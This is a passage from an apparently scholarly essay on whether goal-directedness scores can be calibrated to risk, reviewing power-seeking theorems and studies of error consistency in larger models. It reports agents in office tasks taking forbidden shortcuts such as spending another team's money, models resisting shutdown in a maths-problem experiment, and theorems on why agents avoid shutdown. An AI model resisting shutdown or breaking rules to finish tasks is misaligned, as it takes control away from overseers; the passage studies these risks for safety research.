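Evidence of this kind could show that a system scored low because it represented its environment inaccurately, rather than because it wasn't pursuing the goal. That is not reassuring in a safety argument, because a system that pursues a harmful goal with an inaccurate representation of its environment will look harmless until that representation improves.

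### From a score to a probability of harm

Everitt's formula implies a simple relation to harm, although the paper doesn't draw it. Let R be 1 if a specified harm happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that its average is the probability of harm, p. Write r for the probability under random behaviour, m for the probability if the system used all its abilities to cause the harm, and g for its score. Rearranging the formula gives

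p = r + g × (m − r).

By this measure, the risk rises linearly with g, and the slope is proportional to m, so the same small g adds more risk in a more capable system. If r is negligible and people will tolerate a 0.1% risk, g can be at most 0.1%/m. That limit is 0.1 for a system that could cause the harm 1% of the time (m = 0.01) and 0.002 for one that could cause it half the time (m = 0.5).

Testers could estimate m by asking a system outright to cause the harm in a simulation, as they already do when they test for dangerous capabilities. Estimating g is harder, because it has to be the score for the harm itself rather than for a harmless task such as stacking blocks. Measuring that score directly would require knowing p, the same circularity as with MEG. The formula therefore saves work only if g is a stable trait that carries over from harmless goals to harmful ones, or from weaker versions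 of a system to stronger ones.

There is little reason to expect a model's score on an assigned goal to predict how strongly it pursues an unassigned one. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They add that developers may have trained models to be brief or quick, and that these goals compete with careful measuring. A score of 0.8 could come from a careless model with no other goals, or from a model that put the rest of its effort into another goal. A model with a hidden goal could even score 1 if doing the assigned task well helped it achieve that goal.

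Pursuing an assigned goal takes some of the same skills as pursuing an unassigned one. A model that loses track of a task after ten steps will probably also lose track of a hidden plan. The score would then roughly indicate how competently a system could pursue a goal of its own, but not whether it has one. The forum post suggests using the test to detect models that deliberately underperform, since an unexpectedly low score would be a warning sign. It also expresses doubt that the test measures the instrumental reasoning needed for scheming.

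### Misconduct in agents with assigned tasks

To learn how much risk a goal-directedness score corresponds to, researchers would have to score a set of systems and count how often the same systems behave harmfully. Some published studies do part of this, but none seems to do all of it.

The nearest test is in Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026). *Instrumental Choices* gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, such as keeping a service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules, such as spending another team's money without approval. The study recorded separately whether a model finished the task and whether it took the shortcut. Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate depended heavily on the condition, with 210 runs in each.

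| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but the task is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules on the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Stressing the task's importance did not change how often models took the shortcut, but making the shortcut necessary increased the rate ninefold. In most cases where a model took the shortcut, it had tried the official route first. This looks more like persistence on an assigned task than pursuit of a hidden goal, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

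Task completion would have been a poor predictor of misconduct because it hardly varied. Models finished 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open. Rule-breaking varied more. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did in 168 runs each. By the rule of three, their true rates are below about 1.8% on tasks like these. An earlier Gemini and an earlier Claude shared the top of the ranking in the 2025 block-stacking tests. That comparison is weak evidence because the models were different, but it does not suggest that high scores and misconduct go together.

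GPT-5.5 faced a budget shortfall with the official route blocked. It reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. If the return counted only finished tasks, Everitt's formula would give GPT-5.5 a lower score for this, because the model held back from a shortcut that might have worked. A high score would therefore have been a bad sign. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that ethics often calls for partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A high score could be a good sign only if the score also penalized rule-breaking.

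*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, comes closer to varying the goal itself. It tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and independently varied 12 features of the situation, including whether the instructions gave the model a goal and whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted. The researchers counted unsanctioned acts, such as suppressing a message, in 628,653 samples. Adding a goal or a conflict was among the changes with the largest effects, and when either had a clear effect, it increased misconduct 92% of the time. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, though this varied a lot between models.

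The team measured effects as changes in log-odds, the scale that the Scientist AI theorem uses for harm. But the goal was either present or absent, so the results don't show how the effect varies with the goal's strength. The misconduct rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the first versions of the tests typically produced no misconduct and the team had to modify them until some appeared.

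In this study, whether an unsanctioned act would achieve anything made little difference to how often models took it. Järviniemi and colleagues count this as some evidence that models are not strongly driven by consequences, but note that their cues about effectiveness were subtle. In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, making a permitted shortcut useless cut its use from 8.1% to 0.5%. Models could probably tell more easily there whether the shortcut was useful, so the two results may be compatible.

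### Shutdown resistance and the wording of instructions

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a well-known experiment that shows how much such rates can depend on wording. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

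Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. That is a drop of about six nats or more from a change of wording alone, whereas A_safe = 1 in the earlier examples allows a shift of one nat. When researchers at DeepMind explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

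Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence about catastrophic cases, because they came from a single harmless task and the stubborn resistance came mostly from one model. The first set of instructions also conflicted, since a model could not both finish the problems and accept shutdown. We would expect a model that scored high for pursuing its assigned goal to keep working. The raw resistance rate is therefore a poor measure of harm for calibration, although Grok 4's 72% after an explicit instruction is harder to explain this way.

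Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a March 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues that supports a similar conclusion. Scheming was rare in the study's realistic scenarios, but the rate was highly sensitive to short prompt additions that encouraged agency. A single score per model can't capture this sensitivity, so a threshold would have to apply to a model together with its instructions, or with the worst instructions it is likely to receive.

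### What a calibration study would need

A proper study could start with one model and train several versions of it that pursue assigned goals with different persistence but have the same abilities. Comparing models from different companies would be easier, but their safety training differs too, and any link between score and harm could come from that. The researchers would score each version on harmless tasks, count its rule-breaking in realistic work, and repeat the whole exercise with a more capable model. They could then fit

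log-odds of harm = a + b × g + d × c + e × g × c,

where g is the score, c is capability, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. A positive e would mean that the same increase in goal-directedness adds more risk in a more capable system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models break rules in 1% of runs at a score of 0.5. At a score of 0.9, the weaker model breaks them in 2% of runs and the stronger one in 8%. If people tolerate 2%, the cut-off is 0.9 for the weaker model but about 0.63 for the stronger one. The last step would be to predict the rates for new versions in new situations and check the predictions. If versions with a predicted rate of 2% break rules about 2% of the time, the score is calibrated, at least for that kind of harm.

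The rarer a harm is, the more runs it takes to calibrate a score to it. By the usual statistical standards, telling a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs per version. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500, and telling one in a million from two in a million takes about 23 million. The UK study shows that researchers can do tens of thousands of runs per version, so they could calibrate a score to minor misconduct. Extending the curve to catastrophes would mean assuming that they have the same causes as minor misconduct.

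It is also unclear what to check the tests against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. The review leaves out one standard check, whether a test agrees with an accepted measure of the same property, because no such measures exist. None of the 19 studies rated highly on whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible research may never be able to show that findings would hold there.

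### Testing a system that only predicts

Everitt's test requires a system that accepts a goal and acts towards it, but a Predictor receives a question and returns a probability. If accuracy were treated as the goal, an ideal Predictor would score 1, because it uses everything it knows to answer correctly. Lowering that score would make it less useful without making it safer. An agent built around the Predictor could be tested, but it would pursue its assigned goal by design, so its score would not show whether the Predictor itself has goals.

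A more promising test would use questions with several accurate answers. In the earlier example, forecasting a 5% chance that a bank fails keeps its depositors calm, forecasting a 60% chance starts a run, and either forecast is accurate once made. If a Predictor gives the two forecasts equally often, 32.5% of such banks fail. If it always gives the lower forecast, 5% fail. If it gives the lower forecast 60% of the time, 27% fail, so its score for keeping banks open is (32.5 − 27)/(32.5 − 5) = 0.2. The baseline is a random choice among accurate answers, not among all possible outputs. The testers would still have to guess which outcomes to check, and measuring a lean towards keeping banks open might not help them detect a lean towards avoiding shutdown.

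Probes would be harder to interpret in a Predictor than in an agent. A Predictor has to represent a burglar's goal to forecast what the burglar will do next, so finding a goal in its internal activity wouldn't show that the goal is its own. Researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether forecasts on unrelated questions shifted towards that goal.

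## Power-seeking theorems and how little optimisation they need

Until someone runs a proper calibration study, we have to rely partly on theory to judge whether a weak goal becomes dangerous in a capable system. The most relevant theorems concern power-seeking, which here means keeping options open or gaining control over what happens. They apply to agents whose goals are unknown, as the goal behind a residue usually is. But most of them assume that the agent pursues its goal well, so applying them to a residue takes further work.

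### Why most goals favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a formal theory of what perfect optimisers tend to do. In this theory, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, and a discount rate determines how much later rewards count. The power of a state is, roughly, how well a perfect optimiser could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

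Suppose a cleaning robot comes to a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a cupboard where somebody will switch it off for good. The right branch leads to a hall with doors to three rooms, and the robot will stay in whichever room it enters. We give the robot a random goal by assigning utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the cupboard and the three rooms in random order. The best room is then worth 2.75 on average and the cupboard only 1.5, so the hall gives the robot more power. A perfect optimiser enters the cupboard only if it is worth 3, so it goes right for three-quarters of the goals.

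Turner and colleagues prove a more general result by swapping utilities. If a goal makes the cupboard the best place, swapping the utilities of the cupboard and the first room makes that room the best place instead. Whenever the options on one side of a choice include a relabelled copy of the options on the other, at least as many rearrangements of a goal favour the larger side as favour the smaller one. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one possible future, so the result covers many choices about shutdown. They also conjecture that far-sighted optimisers would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

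The tendency depends on foresight. If rewards are random and independent, an agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to enter the cupboard as the hall.

### Retargetable decision-makers

No real system optimises perfectly, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces perfect optimisation with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule here takes a goal and returns a probability for each outcome. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if some rearrangement of the utilities turns every goal for which the rule favours A into a goal for which it favours B. It is n-retargetable if n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same goal.

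For an n-retargetable rule, at least n goals favour B for every goal that favours A, within any family of rearranged goals. This is because each goal that favours A can be rearranged into n goals that favour B, with none counted twice. At the robot's fork, a perfect optimiser is 3-retargetable from the cupboard to the rooms, because the cupboard can swap utilities with any of the three rooms. This three-to-one ratio gives the same three-quarters as before.

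Many imperfect rules satisfy the condition. Turner and Tadepalli list satisficers, which choose at random among outcomes that are good enough, and rules that draw a few random outcomes and keep the best. They also list quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, soft-optimal rules with any positive β, and even a rule that always picks the worst outcome.

In one of their examples, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 always chooses fruit in two of the six orders. In the other four, it is equally likely to choose the ghost or a fruit, so no order makes it favour the ghost. A rule that always chose the ghost, whatever the utilities, would not be retargetable.

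The theorem counts goals and doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues them, so it doesn't rule out a safe amount of optimisation. A rule that ignores utilities and picks one of the robot's four places at random ends up on the right three-quarters of the time, as often as a perfect optimiser with a random goal. Any rule that depends only on the utilities of the four places picks each of them a quarter of the time, averaged over the shuffled goals. The result is three-quarters because three of the four places are on the right, and it would be the same for any β.

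These rules, unlike most weak systems, can bring about whichever outcome they select. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A system with little skill or little drive is more like the random steering, so a better model of residual goal-directedness would have the robot choose its moves one at a time.

### A weak goal at the fork

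A robot that moves at random goes right half the time. Now give it a weak goal, with a rationality parameter β that governs both its choice at the fork and its choice of room. Write u for the utility of the cupboard and V for the average utility the robot would get in the hall, given how it chooses rooms. It goes right with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V − u))).

Averaging over the shuffled goals gives these results.

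| β | Chance of going right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.003% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 74.7% |
| Infinite | 75% |

The chance that the robot goes right exceeds 50% for every β above zero. If it chose a room at random, V would be the plain average of the three rooms. That average is above the cupboard's value by 2 or 2/3, or below it by 2/3 or 2, each for a quarter of the goals, so the robot would go right exactly half the time. With any positive β, it picks better rooms more often than worse ones, which raises V above the plain average and the chance of going right above half.

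Any β above zero therefore has some effect, but the effect starts very small. For small β, the excess over 50% is about 28% of β squared, so cutting β to a tenth cuts the excess to a hundredth. This average understates how much the robot steers, because goals that favour the cupboard nearly cancel goals that favour the hall. For a particular goal, the lean is proportional to β rather than to its square. If the cupboard is worth 0, for example, a robot with β = 0.01 goes right 50.5% of the time.

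Extra options make little difference to a weak optimiser. If the hall had 999 rooms with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 3, a perfect optimiser with a random goal would go right 99.9% of the time. A robot with β = 0.01 would go right only about 50.002% of the time, because it would choose among the 999 rooms almost at random.

Greater capability can also make a system more retargetable, as Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword there. If it stayed in the first room because keys were worth more than swords, swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and therefore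 more prone to power-seeking. Their reasoning concerns what a system can learn to do for a reward, not how strongly it pursues a goal nobody gave it.

### Fixed β and fixed leaks

More capable systems can also cause larger changes in the world. How this affects a residue depends on how the residue works, and the effect is very different in two simple models. Both models are illustrations, not results from the power-seeking literature.

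In the first model, β stays fixed as capability grows. Write Δ for the difference in utility between two actions. A soft-optimal system with no other reason to choose between them favours the better one with odds of exp(βΔ). Let β be 0.01. In a low-stakes test with Δ = 10, the odds are 1.1 to 1, so the system chooses the better action 52.5% of the time. Its MEG score for that choice is about 0.001 nats, and testers would need about 3,100 such choices to distinguish it reliably from a coin toss. If the system later becomes capable enough that Δ = 1,000, the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1. It then chooses the better action almost every time, even though β is the same and the test would probably have missed the preference.

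Without the goal, most harmful actions have a probability far below 50%. Suppose a system would take a certain harmful action once in a million opportunities without the goal, and that a goal with β = 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(βΔ). The probability of the action is then 0.015% at Δ = 500, 2.2% at Δ = 1,000 and 77% at Δ = 1,500. If the highest tolerable probability is 0.1%, βΔ can be at most 6.9. The cut-off for β is then 0.0069 at Δ = 1,000 but 0.00069 at Δ = 10,000, so no fixed cut-off works for a system whose stakes keep growing.

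In the second model, the system usually has no goal, but it fully pursues one on a fixed fraction of tasks, called the leak rate. A leak rate of one in 10,000 stays the same however capable the system becomes, but greater capability makes each leak more likely to succeed and more damaging when it does. If the possible damage grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, expected harm also grows a hundredfold, which is bad but far smaller than the jump in the first model.

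Leaks are also easier to find in low-stakes tests, because they happen as often at low stakes as at high ones. By the rule of three, 30,000 representative runs without a leak would put the rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That may still be far too high for a widely used system. Over a million tasks, a rate of one in 10,000 produces about 100 leaks, and if each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would require a leak rate of about one in ten million, or one in a billion if every leak caused a disaster.

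A real system would resemble the fixed-β model if it compared actions by their estimated value and its estimates had errors of a roughly constant size. Large differences in value would then affect its choices more reliably than small ones. The goal would also need to be open-ended, like making as much money as possible. If the goal is to deliver one parcel, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, Δ can never exceed 1. With β = 0.01, the odds then stay below 1.02 to 1 whatever the system can do. Training that rescales rewards to a fixed range might have a similar effect.

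A system would resemble the fixed-leak model if something unrelated to the stakes switched its goal on. A rare phrase in the input might do this. An imitator might also fit the model if it occasionally wrote as a person with a dangerous goal, since it could do so equally often however capable it was. But the leak rate might rise with capability if more capable systems encountered more of the unusual situations that trigger the goal.

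Testers could tell the models apart by raising the stakes in simulations and checking whether the rate of misconduct rises. In the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took forbidden shortcuts just as often when a task was described as critical, which is weak evidence for a fixed rate. But calling a task critical may not change what an agent stands to gain, and those agents were pursuing goals the researchers assigned.

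### How far random desires lead to power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that random goals favour keeping options open but thinks this supports much weaker conclusions than people have drawn from it. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and finds three biases. The agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its current desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. For example, the third bias applies when the agent is offered a different one of ten prizes each day and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only a tenth of the time, so it should wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

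An action can give an agent more choices later without helping it survive or gain resources. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again whenever it survives. If it can play up to nine rounds, nine of its ten possible plans begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any of these plans would therefore probably risk its life on the first move.

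Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. At the robot's fork, a penalty of 1.5 units of utility for going right reduces the share of goals for which a perfect optimiser goes right from three-quarters to half.

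Gallow proves that random desires are as likely to favour the first of any two plans as the second. This is compatible with the power-seeking results because several plans can share a first step. The robot has four plans and three of them begin by going right, so it probably goes right even though each plan is equally likely to be the best.

In an online discussion of the draft, Gallow said that the best place to object was how the argument assigns probabilities to desires, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who says that "most" goals lead to power-seeking. The developer of a non-agentic system would have to answer it too, because an estimate of the harm from an unknown residual goal depends on which goals are likely.

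Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. Suppose position A gives an agent every option that position B does, and more. A perfect optimiser with a random goal is then more likely to choose A than B. If A also lets the optimiser improve on B in every direction, for instance because more money makes any aim easier to achieve, the optimiser almost certainly chooses A.

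Real choices are rarely that simple, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all of them. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that is content with all but one outcome prefers the first position, which gives it a 100% chance of being content instead of 92%. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. So which position offers more power depends on what kind of goal the agent has.

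The ranking becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal then does better by trying to gain that power, unless it already expects a very good outcome or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney assumes perfect optimisation, but the point also matters for the fixed-β model, because Δ would be largest when near-absolute power is within reach. A weak goal that makes no visible difference in an ordinary office task could matter a great deal in that situation. Such opportunities would be rare in a world where many systems and institutions limit one another.

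### Goals that training has shaped

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems are too weak to support the fear of catastrophe. They show at most that power helps with many goals, but an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Someone may find money useful and still refuse to rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because they also care about other people and the law.

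Thorstad also raises an objection that uses the counting argument's own reasoning. Suppose designers replace the robot's cupboard with a locked wing of 100 harmless rooms, which the robot can never leave. The wing now contains 100 of the 103 possible outcomes, so a perfect optimiser with a random goal enters it 97% of the time. If that is right, designers have an easy defence against power-seeking. One could reply that a sensible robot would see the 100 rooms as practically the same and value them alike. But then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the robot will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

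This objection seems right about the exact fractions, since the three-quarters figure is meaningful only if the robot's goal distinguishes between the three rooms. The objection weakens the broader point less, because an agent that is switched off can't do anything further for its goal, however we count the states.

A third objection is that shuffling an agent's values ignores how the agent came to have them. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an elderly woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who prefers robbery, but upbringing and moral learning made the helper unlikely to end up with those values. Training might likewise make harmful goals unlikely, even if they greatly outnumber harmless ones.

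That is a good reply to an argument about goals that developers deliberately train into a system. It is less reassuring about a residual goal, because nobody chose it and developers know less about its direction. But a residual goal need not be random either. The grid-world model's tendency to pursue useless keys, for example, probably had a more specific origin than a random draw from all possible goals.

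Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training by considering only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. Several goals can meet this condition. For example, if a game always puts a coin at the end of the level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what the agent did in training. An agent that learned the second goal will run past the coin when somebody moves it.

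They then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose carrying on would let it keep returning to any of n places. For each goal that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and any one of these places gives a goal that favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the place's reward repeatedly but can shut down only once. The swap only affects states that never came up in training, so the new goal fits the training data equally well. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the data therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% with nine places and 99% with 99.

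This partly answers Thorstad, since it leaves out goals that training has ruled out. But it relies on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar say need further work. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal that fits the training data must be equally likely. It must give enough weight to future rewards, and rewards can't be negative, because an agent that expected only losses might choose to shut down. The new situation must also lead only to states that never came up in training. If developers trained the agent on similar shutdowns, many of the swaps would change what it should have done in training, so the theorem would no longer count the goals those swaps produce.

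The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues the learned goal perfectly. Even if 99% of the goals that fit the training data favour avoiding shutdown, a system that pursues one of them very weakly may choose almost at random when little is at stake. For a non-agentic design, the theorem is more useful as a warning that a Predictor's good record in training wouldn't show what any residual goal it had would favour in situations unlike those in training.

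Other critics question earlier steps in the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that an agent must preserve its goals to be instrumentally rational, which challenges one of the tendencies that Gallow accepts. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that claims about useful means need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't provide what the argument needs. Formal models define promoting a goal as increasing expected utility, but it is less clear what would count as promoting the goal of a real network that has only a slight tendency towards one.

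*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) looks for these tendencies during training by examining checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open language model OLMo-3. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference with the goal of maximising its effect on climate action, and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. Another language model then rates the response from 0 to 1 for unrequested goals such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Because the scenario assigns the model a goal, it tests what the model will do for that goal rather than whether the model has a weak goal of its own.

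## Experiments on whether larger models pursue goals more consistently

The power-seeking theorems don't establish whether a system's drive becomes steadier as the system grows. If it does, a residual drive that is harmless in one Predictor could be larger in its successor, on top of any rise in the stakes. Two studies of language models bear on this, and they seem at first to disagree. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that the preferences models state become more consistent with scale. But Hägele, Gema and colleagues found in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) that the errors of larger models are sometimes less consistent.

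### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues give a model the same question many times, usually 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right answer, so it measures consistent mistakes. Variance is the scatter of the individual answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 as the bias disappears.

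Suppose a question has four options and the right one is A. One model answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The average answer is then (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) and the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The average squared distance between the individual answers and their average is 0.48, which is the variance. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.48/1.20, or 40%. A second model also answers A 40% of the time but spreads its mistakes evenly over B, C and D. Its squared bias is 0.48 and its variance is 0.72, so its error-incoherence is 60%. The two models are equally accurate, but the first one's mistakes look more like a preference for B. (The main multiple-choice results in the paper use a logarithmic version of the split, which gives similar patterns.)

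On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that gets better at the test automatically becomes more "incoherent". If a model's code passes 90% of the time, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 90%. If the code passes 10% of the time, error-incoherence is 10%. Over several tests, it depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that always fails the same one of ten tests and passes the rest scores 0%, while a model that fails each test 10% of the time scores 90%, although both fail equally often.

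### The effects of longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The tasks included hard science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its training objectives.

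Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on all of these tasks. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same science question. Answers with longer reasoning were much less consistent than those with shorter reasoning, though about equally accurate. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions. But instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger reasoning budget probably helps models go back and correct their mistakes.

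Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. For example, if the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.009 and error-incoherence from 75% to 9%, so the remaining error is almost entirely consistent. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

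One experiment on the effect of model size grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models did better on every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. As model size increased, squared bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

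### A smaller lean that makes up more of the error

Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while the amount of consistent error falls, or fall while that amount rises. The table uses invented numbers that follow the Qwen3 pattern.

| Model and questions | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, easy or hard questions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Large model, easy questions | 0.05 | 0.025 | 33% |
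| Large model, hard questions | 0.05 | 0.10 | 67% |

The consistent part of the error has shrunk to a quarter of its old size on both the easy and the hard questions. Its share of the total error has grown from a half to two-thirds on the easy questions but fallen to a third on the hard ones. Someone who looked only at the shares would conclude that the large model had become more single-minded on easy questions and less so on hard ones, even though its consistent error is the same on both.

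For a threshold claim, the absolute amount of bias matters more than its share, and that amount has to fall fast enough to offset any rise in the stakes. Because the formula squares the bias, cutting the squared term to a quarter only halves the bias.

### Small models that imitate an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that walks downhill to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each. Each training example contained only a position and the program's next step, both written as digits, and the network had to predict the step from the position. The researchers then started each network at 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps from each, adding each predicted step to its position.

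Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom of the bowl. As size increased, the squared bias fell much faster than the variance, so a growing share of the remaining error came from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over a long sequence of steps. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

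This result is relevant to non-agentic AI because the networks learned only to predict. When the researchers treated the predictions as moves, the networks moved toward the program's goal, and the larger ones got closer to it. A Predictor trained on records of people pursuing their goals might do something similar if somebody carried out the actions it predicted. The goal would come from the data and from how people used the system, so low residual goal-directedness in the Predictor itself wouldn't prevent this behavior.

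### Objections and the team's replies

The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or increased with model size. In the Gemma 3 family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of results show a clear rise in incoherence. But those two are the bowl experiment and an opinion survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. For general-purpose language models the evidence is mixed, which supports the more modest claim in Sohl-Dickstein's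 reply that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors less random.

RobertM also argued that the bowl experiment provides almost no evidence about misalignment, because the small networks simply weren't capable enough to reach the bottom. A commenter on the post thought it was still evidence that models learn the right target before they become good general optimisers, but wasn't sure how strong. That evidence seems weak, because every walk in the training data led to the same goal, so the networks had little chance to learn a different one.

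RobertM's main objection is to the error-incoherence measure itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score very high on it, and RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better situation, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and over time. That holds if the variance comes from goals that change from run to run, but variance can also come from noise around a steady goal that every copy shares.

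Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors is unpredictable, and the measure could count that as incoherence. A system that fits the fixed-leak model would cause a similar problem. If it did the right thing in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and pursued a harmful goal in the remaining one, its error-incoherence on a pass-or-fail measure would be 99.99%, and 30 samples would probably include no leak.

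Other critics focused on the results for reasoning length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the paper's conclusion. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

The team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of its writing had overstated the implications for alignment. It revised its blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". One defender of the work called it "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. The defender argued that a highly capable system with the wrong objective should fail the same way each time, so inconsistent failures are slight evidence against AI turning out that way.

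### Preferences that grow more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues studied models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models. Each question offered two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't be mistaken for a preference between outcomes.

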